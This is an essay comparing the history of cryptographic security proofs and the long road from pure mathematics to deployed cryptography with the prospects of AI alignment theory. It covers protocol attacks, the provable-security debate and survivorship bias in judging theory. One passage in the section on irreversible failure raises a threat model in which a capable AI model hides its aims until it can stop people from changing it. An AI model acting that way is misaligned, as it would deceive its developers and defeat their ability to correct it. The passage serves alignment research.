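WPA2 protects Wi-Fi networks. When a laptop joins one, it and the access point already share a secret derived from the password. They exchange four messages to agree on a fresh session key. The first two carry random numbers, from which both sides compute the key. In the third, the access point confirms the key, and the laptop installs it and starts encrypting. The laptop sends the fourth as an acknowledgement. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side is right about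 whom it shares the key with.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could block the fourth message. The access point then treats the third message as lost and resends it. The laptop installs the same key again and resets the counter meant to make each packet's encryption different. Its next packets are therefore encrypted with the same random-looking strings as earlier ones, and an attacker who knows what was in one packet can read another encrypted with the same string. Some Android and Linux devices were even more vulnerable because they erased the key from memory after first installing it, so the second time they installed a key made entirely of zeros.

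The basic attack doesn't contradict the 2005 theorem, because the attacker never learns the session key. The proof didn't model key installation, so it couldn't rule out a device installing the same key twice. The main cause was the standard rather than careless programming. The standard required devices to accept a repeated third message, which made the devices that followed it vulnerable. Windows and iOS violated the standard by ignoring the repeated message, so they escaped the main attack.

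### Evidence that proofs helped

A fair comparison also has to include schemes without proofs, such as the RSA encryption format that Bleichenbacher attacked in 1998. A valid message in that format began with the bytes 0 and 2, and many servers returned an error if a decrypted message did not. RSA preserves multiplication, so an attacker who had intercepted the encryption of m could multiply it by the encryption of a chosen number s, and the server would decrypt the result as m·s modulo n. If the server returned no error, the attacker learned that m·s modulo n lay in a narrow range. About a million well-chosen queries were enough to work out m.

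OAEP is designed so that an attacker can't feasibly alter a ciphertext to produce another valid one, so the attacker learns nothing when the server rejects the altered version. This only holds if the server rejects every invalid ciphertext in the same way. In 2001 James Manger showed that if a server reveals which check failed, about a thousand queries can be enough to break OAEP.

The engineers who maintained TLS kept the old format for compatibility and told programmers to hide the errors. In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that many popular websites, including Facebook, still revealed the errors. A design that relies on programmers to take a special precaution seems to stay dangerous for a long time.

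TLS 1.3 dropped the format. Researchers also analysed its drafts as engineers wrote them, between 2014 and 2018, whereas they had found most of the flaws in earlier versions after release. Cas Cremers and colleagues, for example, used a program that searches for attacks on a model of a protocol, and found that a proposed extension would let an attacker impersonate a user. The engineers changed the design before anyone depended on it.

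Even so, in 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack that works on TLS 1.3 when two computers share a key in advance and either can start a connection. An attacker can send a computer's own messages back to it, so that it connects to itself but treats the connection as one to the other computer. It is also hard to say how much of TLS 1.3's strength comes from proofs, because its designers also removed many old options and could learn from two decades of attacks on earlier versions.

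### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes began a long argument in 2004 with their paper *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. They thought the term misled outsiders about what the proofs guarantee. Specialists had taken seven years to notice the gap in the proof for OAEP, and many other reductions were too loose to guarantee anything at real key sizes. They concluded that stating and proving theorems, as mathematicians do, was often of limited relevance to cryptography.

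Menezes found a stronger example the next year. Hugo Krawczyk had taken an older method for two parties to agree on a key, which had no security proof, and published a version with one, called HMQV. Relying on the proof, Krawczyk left out a check on the parties' public keys that had slowed the older method. Menezes found a mistake in the proof and attacks that worked because the check was missing, so the proof had made the scheme less secure.

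Oded Goldreich, one of the field's main theorists, wrote in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that it felt ridiculous to answer such a claim, which he blamed on philosophical flaws and misconceptions about 25 years of research. His textbook *Foundations of Cryptography* has a better argument for the theorists' side, which is that a designer can justify an assumption about how much an attacker can compute, but not one about which strategy the attacker will use. Goldreich did not defend everything that Koblitz and Menezes criticised. He was one of the three people who produced the 1998 counterexamples to the random oracle model.

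Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs are useful. A proof can rule out whole categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest, and difficulty in finding a proof can point to a real weakness. But they also cite a remark by Brian Snow, formerly of the NSA, that a proof helps attackers too, by showing them which attacks aren't worth trying.

Goldreich's argument is a good reason to want a definition that covers every strategy. SSH had such a definition, but the successful attack used something the definition did not mention. Better definitions can fix this after an attack, as Paterson and Watson's did, but nobody, including Koblitz and Menezes, has a general test for whether a definition is complete. Schemes without proofs fail to the same kinds of overlooked attack.

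### Christiano's test

It was apparently Wei Dai who asked Christiano why the cryptography analogy had not made him more pessimistic about alignment, as it had made Dai. Dai's homepage lists cryptographic work, posts on the forum where the exchange took place, and involvement in a company that makes SSH software.

Christiano wasn't sure, and said he might become more pessimistic if he studied concrete cases in which people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, practical systems fail mostly because people don't make security a priority, and theorists can usually describe attacks that a security model leaves out. He expected that even a layperson with a theoretical background, such as himself, could describe such attacks fairly quickly for almost any system with a proof. He also questioned how closely alignment resembles security analysis.

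He suggested a test that would compare the model in a proof of SSH's security with a modern implementation. The proof might have no important weakness, or it might have one that was already known, that an interested layperson could find with moderate effort, or that an expert could find with a lot of effort. He guessed that one was already known or, if not, that a layperson could find one.

Some of the history supports him. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre knew in 2002 that SSH decryption could fail in several ways, even though their game treated all failures alike. Outsiders could spot gaps in other proofs too. In a reply to Dai's attack, Möller (2002) pointed out that a 2001 proof for TLS with CBC mode assumed random starting blocks, which the real protocol did not use. He also suggested a fix. Nine years later, researchers used that weakness to steal login cookies from web browsers.

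OpenSSH's developers also got good advice early, in June 2002, when Schellekens (2002) pointed them to the recommendation in *Provably Fixing the SSH Binary Packet Protocol* to use counter mode. A developer had remarked that a change was more likely if someone sent in the code. OpenSSH made counter mode its first choice only after Albrecht, Paterson and Watson found their attack. This looks very much like the failure of priorities that Christiano described.

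People who recognise a type of attack can still misjudge how serious it is. Wagner (2001) recalled that more than two years earlier he had looked for attacks on SSH that exploited its error messages. The best one he found needed about a million interactions with the server, so he considered it very minor until a security company published a better one. OpenSSH's developers had few technical details when they first heard of the plaintext-recovery attack, and Miller (2008) described it in *OpenSSH security advisory* as substantially similar to a weakness known since 2002. But the usual precaution against the older weakness, sending a dummy packet first, does nothing against the new attack.

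So Christiano's guess was right for the 2002 proof by the time he made it, because the attack was already 12 years old. The guess would have been less clearly right in 2002. A layperson could have noticed that the model assumes packets arrive whole, but it took experts to see that this assumption hid a way to read messages, and nobody published the attack for six years. In 2023 Fabian Bäumer, Marcus Brinkmann and Jörg Schwenk showed that an attacker could also delete messages from the start of an encrypted SSH connection without either side noticing. Their attack depends on how the opening handshake affects the numbering of later packets, so an analysis of the encrypted packets alone would miss it.

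Theorists can often name what a proof leaves out, but this is only limited reassurance, because the list can be very long and most items on it never matter. Publishing the list with the proof is a partial remedy. Albrecht, Marekova and colleagues (2025) did this when they proved results about the key exchange in the messaging app Telegram, documenting how their model differs from the real software and why. Alignment researchers could do the same, although they would still have to work out which differences are dangerous.

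### If the first failure is the last

Cryptographers found the flaw in OCB2 14 years after its proof appeared, the flaw in WPA2 after 12 years, and the length-field attack on SSH after about six. These delays were tolerable because people could still repair the systems once the flaws were found. OpenSSH changed its default settings, ISO withdrew OCB2, and Wi-Fi manufacturers issued updates that stop a device from installing the same key twice. However, repairs do not recover stolen data, and many old devices never receive them.

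Developers can retrain a model whose faults they notice, so many alignment failures are as repairable as a broken protocol. But if a very capable model hides its aims until it can prevent people from changing it, developers may never get to apply what they learn to a later version. Overlooking a condition in a proof would then do much more harm than it did with OCB2.

Christiano proposed looking for failures before deployment. Where a failure would be catastrophic, he wanted proofs of whatever properties can be proved, demonstrations of how the system could fail if important claims were wrong, and experiments that make training as bad as possible under conditions where the safety argument should still hold. Researchers attacked drafts of TLS 1.3 in a similar way. In another thread, a commenter who also seems to be Dai feared that nearly correct alignment ideas could be worse than none, because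 people would feel safer building more powerful AI. SSH gives that fear some support, since the 2002 proof was one reason people trusted a design that attackers could already have exploited.

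## How long mathematics took to reach practical use

In 1940 the number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* that nobody had yet found "any warlike purpose to be served by the theory of numbers" or by relativity, and that nobody was likely to do so for many years. Defenders of research with no obvious use often cite this, because number theory now protects military messages and most of the web.

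Hardy was writing during a war and meant the remark as a comfort. In *Hardy's deep sigh*, Skovsmose calls it a thesis of innocence, the claim that "real" mathematics, such as advanced number theory, does no harm. Hardy was not proud that his subject was useless, and he thought any mathematician would welcome an honourable use for it. He also accepted that he might turn out to be wrong, since nobody had foreseen how physicists would use matrices and groups.

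Relativity found a use within a few decades. The mathematics magazine Plus gives the example of GPS, which the American military built. Number theory took 33 years, counting to the first secret work on what became RSA. But that work needed only an 18th-century theorem that undergraduates learn. This fits Hardy's view that the elementary parts of mathematics are the useful ones, although elliptic curves fit it less well.

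### Euler's theorem and RSA

Leonhard Euler published the theorem in 1763. Write φ(n) for the number of whole numbers from 1 to n that share no factor with n (other than 1). Euler proved that if m shares no factor with n, then

m^φ(n) ≡ 1 (mod n).

For the primes p = 3 and q = 11, n = 33. Of the numbers from 1 to 33, 11 are multiples of 3, three are multiples of 11, and 33 is both. That leaves φ(33) = 33 − 11 − 3 + 1 = 20. It is quicker to calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1).

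The theorem is true because multiplying each of those 20 numbers by m and keeping the remainders after dividing by 33 gives the same 20 numbers in a different order. The product of the list is therefore unchanged modulo 33, even though it now contains 20 extra factors of m, so m^20 must be 1 modulo 33.

RSA uses the theorem like this:

1. The owner of the key publishes n = 33 and an exponent, e = 3.
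2. The owner finds a secret exponent d for which 3d is one more than a multiple of 20. Here d = 7, because 21 = 20 + 1.
3. To send the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder, 31.
4. The owner computes 31^7 modulo 33. Since 31 ≡ −2, this is (−2)^7 = −128, and adding 132 (4 × 33) gives 4.

In effect the owner has computed m^21, which is m^20 × m, and Euler's theorem turns m^20 into 1. (Messages such as 3 and 11 share a factor with 33, so the theorem does not cover them, but decryption works for them too.)

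An eavesdropper knows n = 33 and e = 3, but needs φ(n) = 20 to find d in the same way. Anyone who knows φ(n) can factor n. In the example, p + q = 33 − 20 + 1 = 14 and pq = 33, so p and q are the solutions of x² − 14x + 33 = 0.

James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ argued in 1970 that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key, but he did not know a function that would make this work. In 1973 a colleague described the problem to Clifford Cocks, a new recruit who had studied number theory, and Cocks found a version of RSA that evening. GCHQ apparently never used it, partly because computers were too slow, and kept it secret until 1997.

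Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman posed the problem publicly in 1976. For months, Rivest and Shamir proposed schemes and Leonard Adleman broke them. By April 1977 the three had RSA, 214 years after Euler's theorem but only a year after the problem became public. Their company published a standard format for RSA in 1991, and from 1995 Netscape's web browser used RSA to protect credit card numbers.

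### Elliptic curves and key exchange

An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. A line through two of its points usually meets the curve at a third, and reflecting that point in the horizontal axis gives what mathematicians call the sum of the first two. Henri Poincaré studied this arithmetic in 1901, for points whose coordinates are fractions.

Cryptographers use remainders modulo a large prime as the coordinates. A computer can quickly add up k copies of a point P to get kP, even if k is enormous, by repeated doubling. Working out k from P and kP seems to be very hard. This lets two people agree on a secret over a public channel. One picks a number a and sends aP, the other picks b and sends bP, and both can compute the secret, abP.

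Diffie and Hellman had published this kind of key exchange in 1976, using powers of a number modulo a prime. In 1985 Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz independently proposed using elliptic curves instead. The best attacks on the older version did not seem to work on the curves, so keys could be much shorter.

Standards for elliptic-curve cryptography appeared around 2000, engineers added it to the web's security protocol in 2006, and large websites adopted it in the early 2010s. By then the delay had little to do with mathematics. RSA was already in place, some companies worried about patents, and the problem underlying elliptic-curve cryptography had withstood attacks for less time. According to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), 50.3% of new website certificates in July 2026 still used RSA keys, and the rest used elliptic curves.

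### Lattices from Minkowski to ML-KEM

Hermann Minkowski used lattices to prove facts about whole numbers and published a book on the method in 1896. His main theorem is that a convex region in n dimensions, symmetric about the origin, must contain a lattice point other than the origin if its volume is more than 2ⁿ times that of the box formed by the lattice's basis vectors.

The lattice generated by (5, 8) and (8, 13) has a box of area 5 × 13 − 8 × 8 = 1. A circle with an area of just over 4 has a radius of about 1.13, so the lattice must contain a nonzero vector of about that length or less, such as (1, 0). Minkowski's proof shows that the short vector exists but gives no practical way to find it, and lattice cryptography relies on that gap.

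Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published the LLL algorithm in 1982 to factor polynomials quickly, a problem unrelated to cryptography. Cryptanalysts soon used LLL to attack knapsack schemes. The work that let people build cryptography from lattices came later, with Ajtai's reduction in 1996 and Regev's work on LWE in 2005. NIST asked for post-quantum schemes in 2016 and published the lattice-based ML-KEM standard in August 2024.

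### Zero-knowledge proofs

Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff defined zero-knowledge proofs in 1985 while studying how much knowledge a proof has to reveal, a question no industry needed answered at the time. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Shamir described a practical way for something like a smart card to prove its identity. The same year, Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, if secure encryption exists, every statement with a short, checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof.

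The general method was far too slow for ordinary use, and theorists and programmers took almost three decades to make it practical. In 2013 a system called Pinocchio produced 288-byte proofs that a computer could check in about 10 milliseconds. Its designers reported that checking was five to seven orders of magnitude faster than in earlier work.

Zcash, a digital currency launched in 2016, uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a payment is valid without revealing who paid whom or how much. In 2025 Google began adding such proofs to its Wallet app so people can prove they are over a certain age without showing their date of birth. An international standard for proving identity with zero-knowledge proofs dates from 1999, but there is no standard equivalent to ML-KEM for the general-purpose proofs in these products.

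### The intervals compared

| | Mathematical idea | First scheme | Standard | Wide use | Idea to scheme | Scheme to wide use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSA | 1763 | 1977 (1973 in secret) | 1991 | Late 1990s | 214 years | About 20 years |
| Elliptic curves | 1901 | 1985 | About 2000 | Early 2010s | 84 years | About 27 years |
| Lattices | 1896 | 1996 | 2024 | 2025 | 100 years | 29 years |
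| Zero-knowledge proofs | 1985 | 1986 | 1999, for identification only | Specialised products since 2016 | 1 year | 30 years, and still not universal |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Pierre de Fermat stated a special case of Euler's theorem in 1640, and Joseph-Louis Lagrange was in effect studying two-dimensional lattices in the 1770s. Counting from those dates, the first two-century wait becomes three centuries, and the wait for lattices becomes two. The intervals in the last column depend much less on such choices, and all are about 20 to 30 years.

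The date of 2025 for lattices comes from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites and counts how many connections use post-quantum key exchange. Among connections made by people rather than bots, the share was 29% at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025). It passed half in the last week of October (Cloudflare, *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025*, 2025), was over 65% in April 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026), and was 73% by December (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next*, 2026). Across all requests, including those from bots, TechnologyChecker found a lower share of 57% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32% a year earlier.

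Most of these connections combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange called X25519, so an attacker has to break both to learn the key. Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) repeats Valsorda's guess about common elliptic curves and gives the curve used in X25519 as an example. If the guess is right, ML-KEM may already be protecting those connections on its own.

The 73% covers only how a browser and Cloudflare agree on a key. As GeekRadar points out, websites still prove their identity with older cryptography, and the connection from Cloudflare to a website's own server is separate. Post-quantum signatures are longer than current ones, which makes certificates harder to replace. Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline for switching completely to post-quantum cryptography from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research.

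### Unforeseen uses and directed theory

The 214 years between Euler and RSA overstate the time it took to get from posing the problem to having a dependable solution. Nobody is known to have asked for a way to send secret messages to strangers until around 1970, and Euler was not looking for one. Number theorists could not have brought RSA forward by a century by working harder, because they had already developed the mathematics it needed. The same is true of Poincaré's curves and Minkowski's lattices.

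Modern cryptographers mostly do *directed* theory, in which someone states a need and researchers look for a way to meet it. Some results reached practice quickly. Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP in 1994, and it was in a standard by 1998. Others took much longer. Rogaway and his colleagues began defining encryption that also reveals tampering around 2000, but it did not become compulsory in TLS until 2018. Shor showed in 1994 that quantum computers would threaten RSA, and NIST published its first replacements 30 years later.

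Zero-knowledge proofs are somewhere in between. Their inventors had a precise problem and expected cryptographers to use the answer, but they could hardly have foreseen digital currencies or age checks on phones. Even theory developed for a purpose may have to wait for practical use.

Alignment theory is also directed at a practical problem. If ARC's researchers found a good way to estimate the risk of catastrophic behaviour, for example, AI developers could start using it straight away. So the two centuries between Euler and RSA are a poor reason to expect alignment theory to take centuries. They also don't justify funding theory with no stated connection to alignment in the hope that it will turn out like number theory. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how often pure theory finds a use, which we can't estimate from four successes.

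The shorter intervals may still be too optimistic for alignment, because they begin when somebody had a precise problem or a first scheme. People wanted to send secret messages for thousands of years before anyone defined secure encryption, so an interval measured from the need would be much longer. Alignment researchers have the need but only parts of a definition, so it isn't clear that the 20 or 30 years have begun for them.

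Cryptographers could also use a large stock of old mathematics. Cocks needed only an evening to devise his encryption scheme because Euler's theorem was already in the textbooks. The mathematics that alignment researchers need might already exist, or they might have to develop it first. A theory of what trained networks compute could be a large piece of new mathematics. Zero-knowledge proofs are a more encouraging example because they relied heavily on a theory of computational difficulty that was less than 20 years old.

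### What shortened the delay

Euler could have understood RSA, but the arithmetic would have taken too long for him to use it. Decrypting a message with a 617-digit key takes about 2,000 squarings of 617-digit numbers. With long multiplication, each squaring takes about 380,000 single-digit multiplications. At one per second, the multiplications for one message would take nearly 25 years, and decryption also requires additions and divisions. In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons noted that multiplying two numbers is much easier than recovering them from their product, but without computers nobody could have turned this into a usable cipher with keys long enough to be safe.

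Computer networks also created the need. If 1,000 people want to write to each other privately and each pair needs its own secret key, they need 499,500 keys. An online shop cannot send a courier with a key to every customer, as a government can to its embassies.

GCHQ's experience gives some idea of how much each factor mattered. By 1973 its staff had a precise problem and a correct solution, but they had slow computers and no commercial customers, and apparently nothing came of it. American researchers found the same solution four years later and formed a company to sell it, but most people did not use it until the web arrived. Having a precise problem seems to have sped up the discovery, and computers and commerce seem to have sped up adoption. The comparison is imperfect because GCHQ's work was secret, so outsiders could not have built products from it.

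Commerce also helps explain why post-quantum encryption spread so quickly. A few companies control most browsers and a large share of servers, and TechnologyChecker attributes the recent growth to changes in their default settings. Cloudflare turned on post-quantum encryption for all its customers' websites in 2022, two years before the standard was final. Elliptic curves took over a decade to go from standards to wide use, while ML-KEM took about 14 months to reach half of Cloudflare's human traffic.

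Alignment researchers have plenty of computing power, and AI companies could put a good method into their products within months. They are less certain to pay for it, because customers notice everyday faults far more than the rare, catastrophic ones that worst-case researchers worry about. AI may also speed up the theory itself. The greatest difference from 1973 is that few questions in alignment theory are yet as clear as Ellis's, which a colleague could explain to Cocks in one conversation and whose answer other mathematicians could check the next day.

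## Survivorship bias in arguments from useful theory

RSA, elliptic curves, lattices and zero-knowledge proofs are famous because they turned out to be useful. Mathematicians have also developed many theories that nobody ever used, and people rarely mention these when they discuss whether theory is worth developing. Judging theory only by the successes people remember is survivorship bias.

Survivorship bias here means confusing the chance that a successful line of research started from theory with the chance that a line of research that started from theory succeeds. These can be very different. Suppose that 100 lines of research started from theory and 5 succeeded, while 20 started from experiments and 1 succeeded. Five of the six successes, or 83%, started from theory, but a line that started from theory had only a 5% chance of success, the same as one that started from experiments.

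Anyone deciding whether to fund alignment theory needs to know how often similar work succeeds. They can't estimate that from a history of successes, however long, because it leaves out the failures.

### How far one success should move an estimate

Suppose we think that either 5% or 20% of theory-first research lines prove useful, with equal probability, so our best estimate is 12.5%. We pick one of 100 such lines at random and find that it proved useful. This result is four times as likely if the true rate is 20%, so we should now be 80% confident in the higher rate. Our estimate rises to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%.

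Suppose instead that an advocate of theory has searched all 100 lines and shows us a success. We learn only that at least one line succeeded. If the lines are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, even at the lower rate. Because we would have expected a success at either rate, our confidence in the higher rate rises only from 50% to about 50.1%, and our estimate stays at 12.5%.

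| Share of lines that pay off | Chance that a randomly chosen line paid off | Chance of at least one success in 100 lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |

The hand-picked success is still some evidence, since someone who thought that only one line of mathematics in 1,000 proves useful should be surprised by it. Several successes are better evidence, provided we know how many lines they came from. If 1% of lines proved useful, there would be only about a 2% chance of four or more successes in 100 lines. In 1,000 lines we would expect about ten, so four would be well below expectation. Nobody knows how many lines of mathematics the four successes in cryptography were picked from, and it isn't clear how to count lines.

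Christiano's own use of cryptography mostly survives this objection, because one example is enough to show that a method like his can work. It would be better evidence of how often such methods work if somebody had picked cryptography in 1980 as the field most like alignment, but everyone who makes the comparison today already knows how cryptography turned out.

### Studies that follow research forward

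A better way to estimate a success rate is to list research projects without regard to their outcomes and follow all of them. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did this for medicine in 2003, and Ioannidis (2006) summarised the results in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*. The 2003 study followed 101 articles, published in six leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a major new way of treating or preventing disease. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of these technologies in published randomised trials, and 19 of those had at least one positive result. Only five technologies were in licensed clinical use, and only one was widely used.

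This sample was favourable because the journals were among the best and the articles promised an application, so ordinary basic research would presumably do worse. However, a follow-up of 20 to 24 years may be too short. According to *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, when a discovery does reach patients, the median time from the discovery to the first highly cited human study is 24 years. The follow-up could therefore have missed many late successes. It also did not count indirect benefits, such as a laboratory technique that other people went on to use.

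Articles with an author from industry were about 10 times as likely as others to lead to human experiments. Working with people who would use the result may help, as it did for Bellare and Rogaway at IBM. But companies may also just join projects that already look promising.

Medicine is an imperfect guide to mathematics, because drugs can fail for reasons that don't apply to theorems. In 2017, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied all fields by linking 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research articles. They gave an article a distance of 1 if a patent cited it, 2 if an article at distance 1 cited it, and so on. About 80% of the articles with at least one citation were linked to a later patent, typically at a distance of 2 to 4. Mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents.

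This study has a huge sample but a weak measure of success. A link to a patent is a far smaller achievement than a treatment in wide use, so the 80% is not directly comparable to the much lower success rate in the medical study, which used a good measure on a small sample. If ten later articles cite each article, three steps forward can reach 1,000 articles, and a single patent that cites any of them puts the original at a distance of 4 or less. The inventor may never have needed the original article, or heard of it. Patents also miss some real uses, because programmers give away a lot of cryptographic software without patenting anything.

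Some research has better prospects than average. Poege and colleagues (2019), in *Science quality and the value of inventions*, found that patents are far more likely to cite articles that scientists cite heavily, and that patents building on such articles are more valuable. An alignment theorist could reasonably argue that a strong research group will beat the base rate, but would still need a rough estimate of that rate.

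A study can also follow research forward in time but start with successful discoveries. *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* reports that clinical articles had cited the original publications for all but one of the discoveries behind the Nobel Prizes in medicine from 1995 to 2018. This check was meant to test whether citations are a reasonable measure of progress towards treatments, and the sample is fine for that purpose. But quoting the result as evidence that basic research nearly always reaches patients would be survivorship bias.

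### Studies that trace inventions backward

In the 1960s, two American government agencies paid for studies that started with finished inventions and looked for the research behind them, and the studies reached almost opposite results.

For Project Hindsight, the US Department of Defense had teams of specialists examine 20 weapons and other military systems to find what made each one better than its predecessor (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, *Project HINDSIGHT*, 1969). The teams traced the improvements to 710 "events", each the conception and testing of a new idea. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% of all the events came from science done with no particular use in mind.

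The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, responded with *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The report traced the origins of magnetic ferrites (a material for computer memory), the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemical technique). About 70% of the events it identified were research done with no particular use in mind.

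| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 20 military systems | 5 mostly civilian innovations |
| How far back it went | About 20 years | To the 1850s |
| Events with no particular use in mind | 0.3% | About 70% |
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how far back the investigators looked. In TRACES, research with no particular use in mind was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, mostly outside Hindsight's limit. The Hindsight teams found that basic research aimed at a specific problem took a median of nine years to reach a weapon system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Hindsight's final report acknowledges that undirected science has been immensely valuable over 50 years or more. If the teams had counted every use of Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations,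 the total would have far exceeded the 710 recent events.

Definitions mattered too. Zachary Pirtle and Jared Moore compared the two studies in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Special Issue on ISTAS 2018* (2019). They noted that investigators could classify the same work, such as demonstrating a new concept, differently under the two schemes. Hindsight also gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a small improvement to a fuse. Each study's findings suited its sponsor's budget.

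Medical researchers had a similar dispute. In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps reported that about 40% of the articles essential to later clinical advances were not clinically oriented. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, which is critical of basic research on animals, reports that Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the work with a revised method and put the share of basic research at between 2% and 21%.

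Even if everyone agreed on a figure, it would be the share of successes that began with theory, which is the wrong probability for judging a new research programme. Hindsight's final report acknowledges that "only successes were studied". Its teams found that over 85% of the technological events happened after somebody working on an application had defined the problem. This fits the story of Ellis and Cocks at GCHQ, but it doesn't show that a clear problem makes success likely, because 85% of the failures may have begun with one too.

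Failures are hard to study partly because they are hard to define. The Navaho missile never entered service, but Hindsight's investigators considered it a very prolific source of useful technology. Failed research also tends to disappear without being refuted because, as Ioannidis observes, scientists have little reason to refute an old idea once interest has moved elsewhere.

A forward study of theoretical cryptography would be feasible. It could take every paper from a few randomly chosen years of the main theory conferences and find out which ones led to anything people use. Choosing 1985 because zero-knowledge proofs appeared that year would bias the result. No such study seems to exist, so any success rate for the kind of theory alignment researchers cite is a guess.

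### Theory-first programmes that disappointed

In the three examples below, researchers in other parts of computer science also began with exact definitions and sought guarantees that hold in every case, but the practical results fell well short of their hopes. A list of disappointments is as biased as a list of successes, so we can't use it to estimate how often this kind of research succeeds either, but the reasons for the disappointments differ in useful ways.

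**Program verification.** In the late 1960s Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare worked out how to prove that a program does what its designer intended. In Hoare's notation, {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the instructions C run, and they finish, then Q is true afterwards. For example,

{x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}

is true because adding 1 to a number that is at least 0 gives a number that is at least 1. There is a rule for each kind of instruction, and chaining the rules together gives a proof about a whole program. The proof covers every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried.

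Many researchers in the 1970s hoped that programmers would routinely prove their programs correct. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that this would not work, because mathematicians trust a proof after others have read, discussed and used it, and nobody would do that with a long, tedious proof about software. In 1996 Tony Hoare, an early advocate of such proofs, asked how software had become so reliable without them. He mostly credited good management, testing and cautious engineering, though he thought that theory had improved programming languages and the way programmers reason.

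In 2009 an Australian team finished a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and the project took around 20 person-years. At that rate, a system with 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years. The work required has fallen since then. The Firefox browser has included some verified cryptographic code since 2017, and AI models can now write computer-checked proofs, as they did for Anthropic's lattice papers. Verification looked like a failure after 25 years but may look like a slow success after 60, so a verdict on a theory-first programme depends a good deal on when it is made.

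**Secure operating systems.** In the 1970s the American military wanted computers that could hold secret and unclassified files at the same time. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a mathematical model whose two main rules are that a program can't read information above its own security level and can't write to a lower one. The second rule is there because a program with access to secrets might be a Trojan horse, which does its job while copying secret files to places where a spy can read them. In one respect this is closer to worst-case alignment than encryption is, because the adversary is a program running inside the system.

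In 1983 the Department of Defense published criteria for such systems, and the highest grade required a formally specified and verified design. Very few products achieved it. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on a system meant for that grade, then cancelled it in 1990, before putting it on sale, because it expected too few customers. The obstacles were at least as much commercial as mathematical. High-assurance systems took years longer to build, and by the time they were ready, buyers wanted features the systems lacked.

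The simplex algorithm for linear programming treats the set of allowed plans as a many-sided solid and moves from corner to corner, improving the plan each time. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty squashed an n-dimensional cube so that a standard version of the algorithm visits all 2ⁿ corners. With n = 50, that is about 10¹⁵ corners, but on practical problems of that size the algorithm usually needs no more than a few hundred steps.

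In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different algorithm, the ellipsoid method, never takes exponential time. Newspapers reported a breakthrough, but the method was far slower than simplex on real problems, and hardly anyone in industry adopted it. The algorithm with the better worst-case guarantee was the worse one in practice. Worst-case guarantees were more useful as a research goal. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar found another algorithm with a good guarantee, and its descendants are fast enough that commercial software now offers them alongside simplex.

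A worst-case alignment researcher could make the same kind of mistake by rejecting a training method over a failure that almost never happens. But someone whose simplex program runs too long can stop it and try another algorithm. If one failure could be irreversible, it makes more sense to worry about rare cases.

### The portfolio defence of pure research

Supporters of pure research can reply that it doesn't need a high success rate to be worthwhile. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study, recalled asking the businessman George Eastman who had done the most useful scientific work in the world. Eastman named Guglielmo Marconi, for radio. Flexner credited James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who had predicted and detected radio waves with no practical purpose in mind. He accepted that much research leads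 nowhere, but thought the waste was tiny compared with the benefits of a few great discoveries, such as those in bacteriology.

Peter Rowlett's *The unplanned impact of mathematics* (2011) made a similar case for mathematics, using seven examples from historians and mathematicians. One is quaternions, a kind of four-part number from 1843 that programmers now use to rotate objects in video games. Another is the problem of packing spheres tightly, which later helped engineers design modems. Rowlett concluded that nobody can know in advance which mathematics will be useful, so mathematicians should follow their curiosity and wait.

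The examples are all winners, and they can't show that a typical piece of mathematics finds a use. But suppose that 100 lines of research cost $1 million each. Of these, 95 produce nothing, four produce benefits worth $10 million each, and one produces benefits worth $1 billion. The whole portfolio costs $100 million and returns $1.04 billion, so funding it was an excellent decision despite the 95 failures. For this argument we need the total cost and the total benefit, and we don't have to know how many lines failed. If the benefits of public-key cryptography exceed the cost of all the number theory anyone has ever done, then number theory was worth paying for. (Strictly, we should count only benefits that would not have arrived anyway.)

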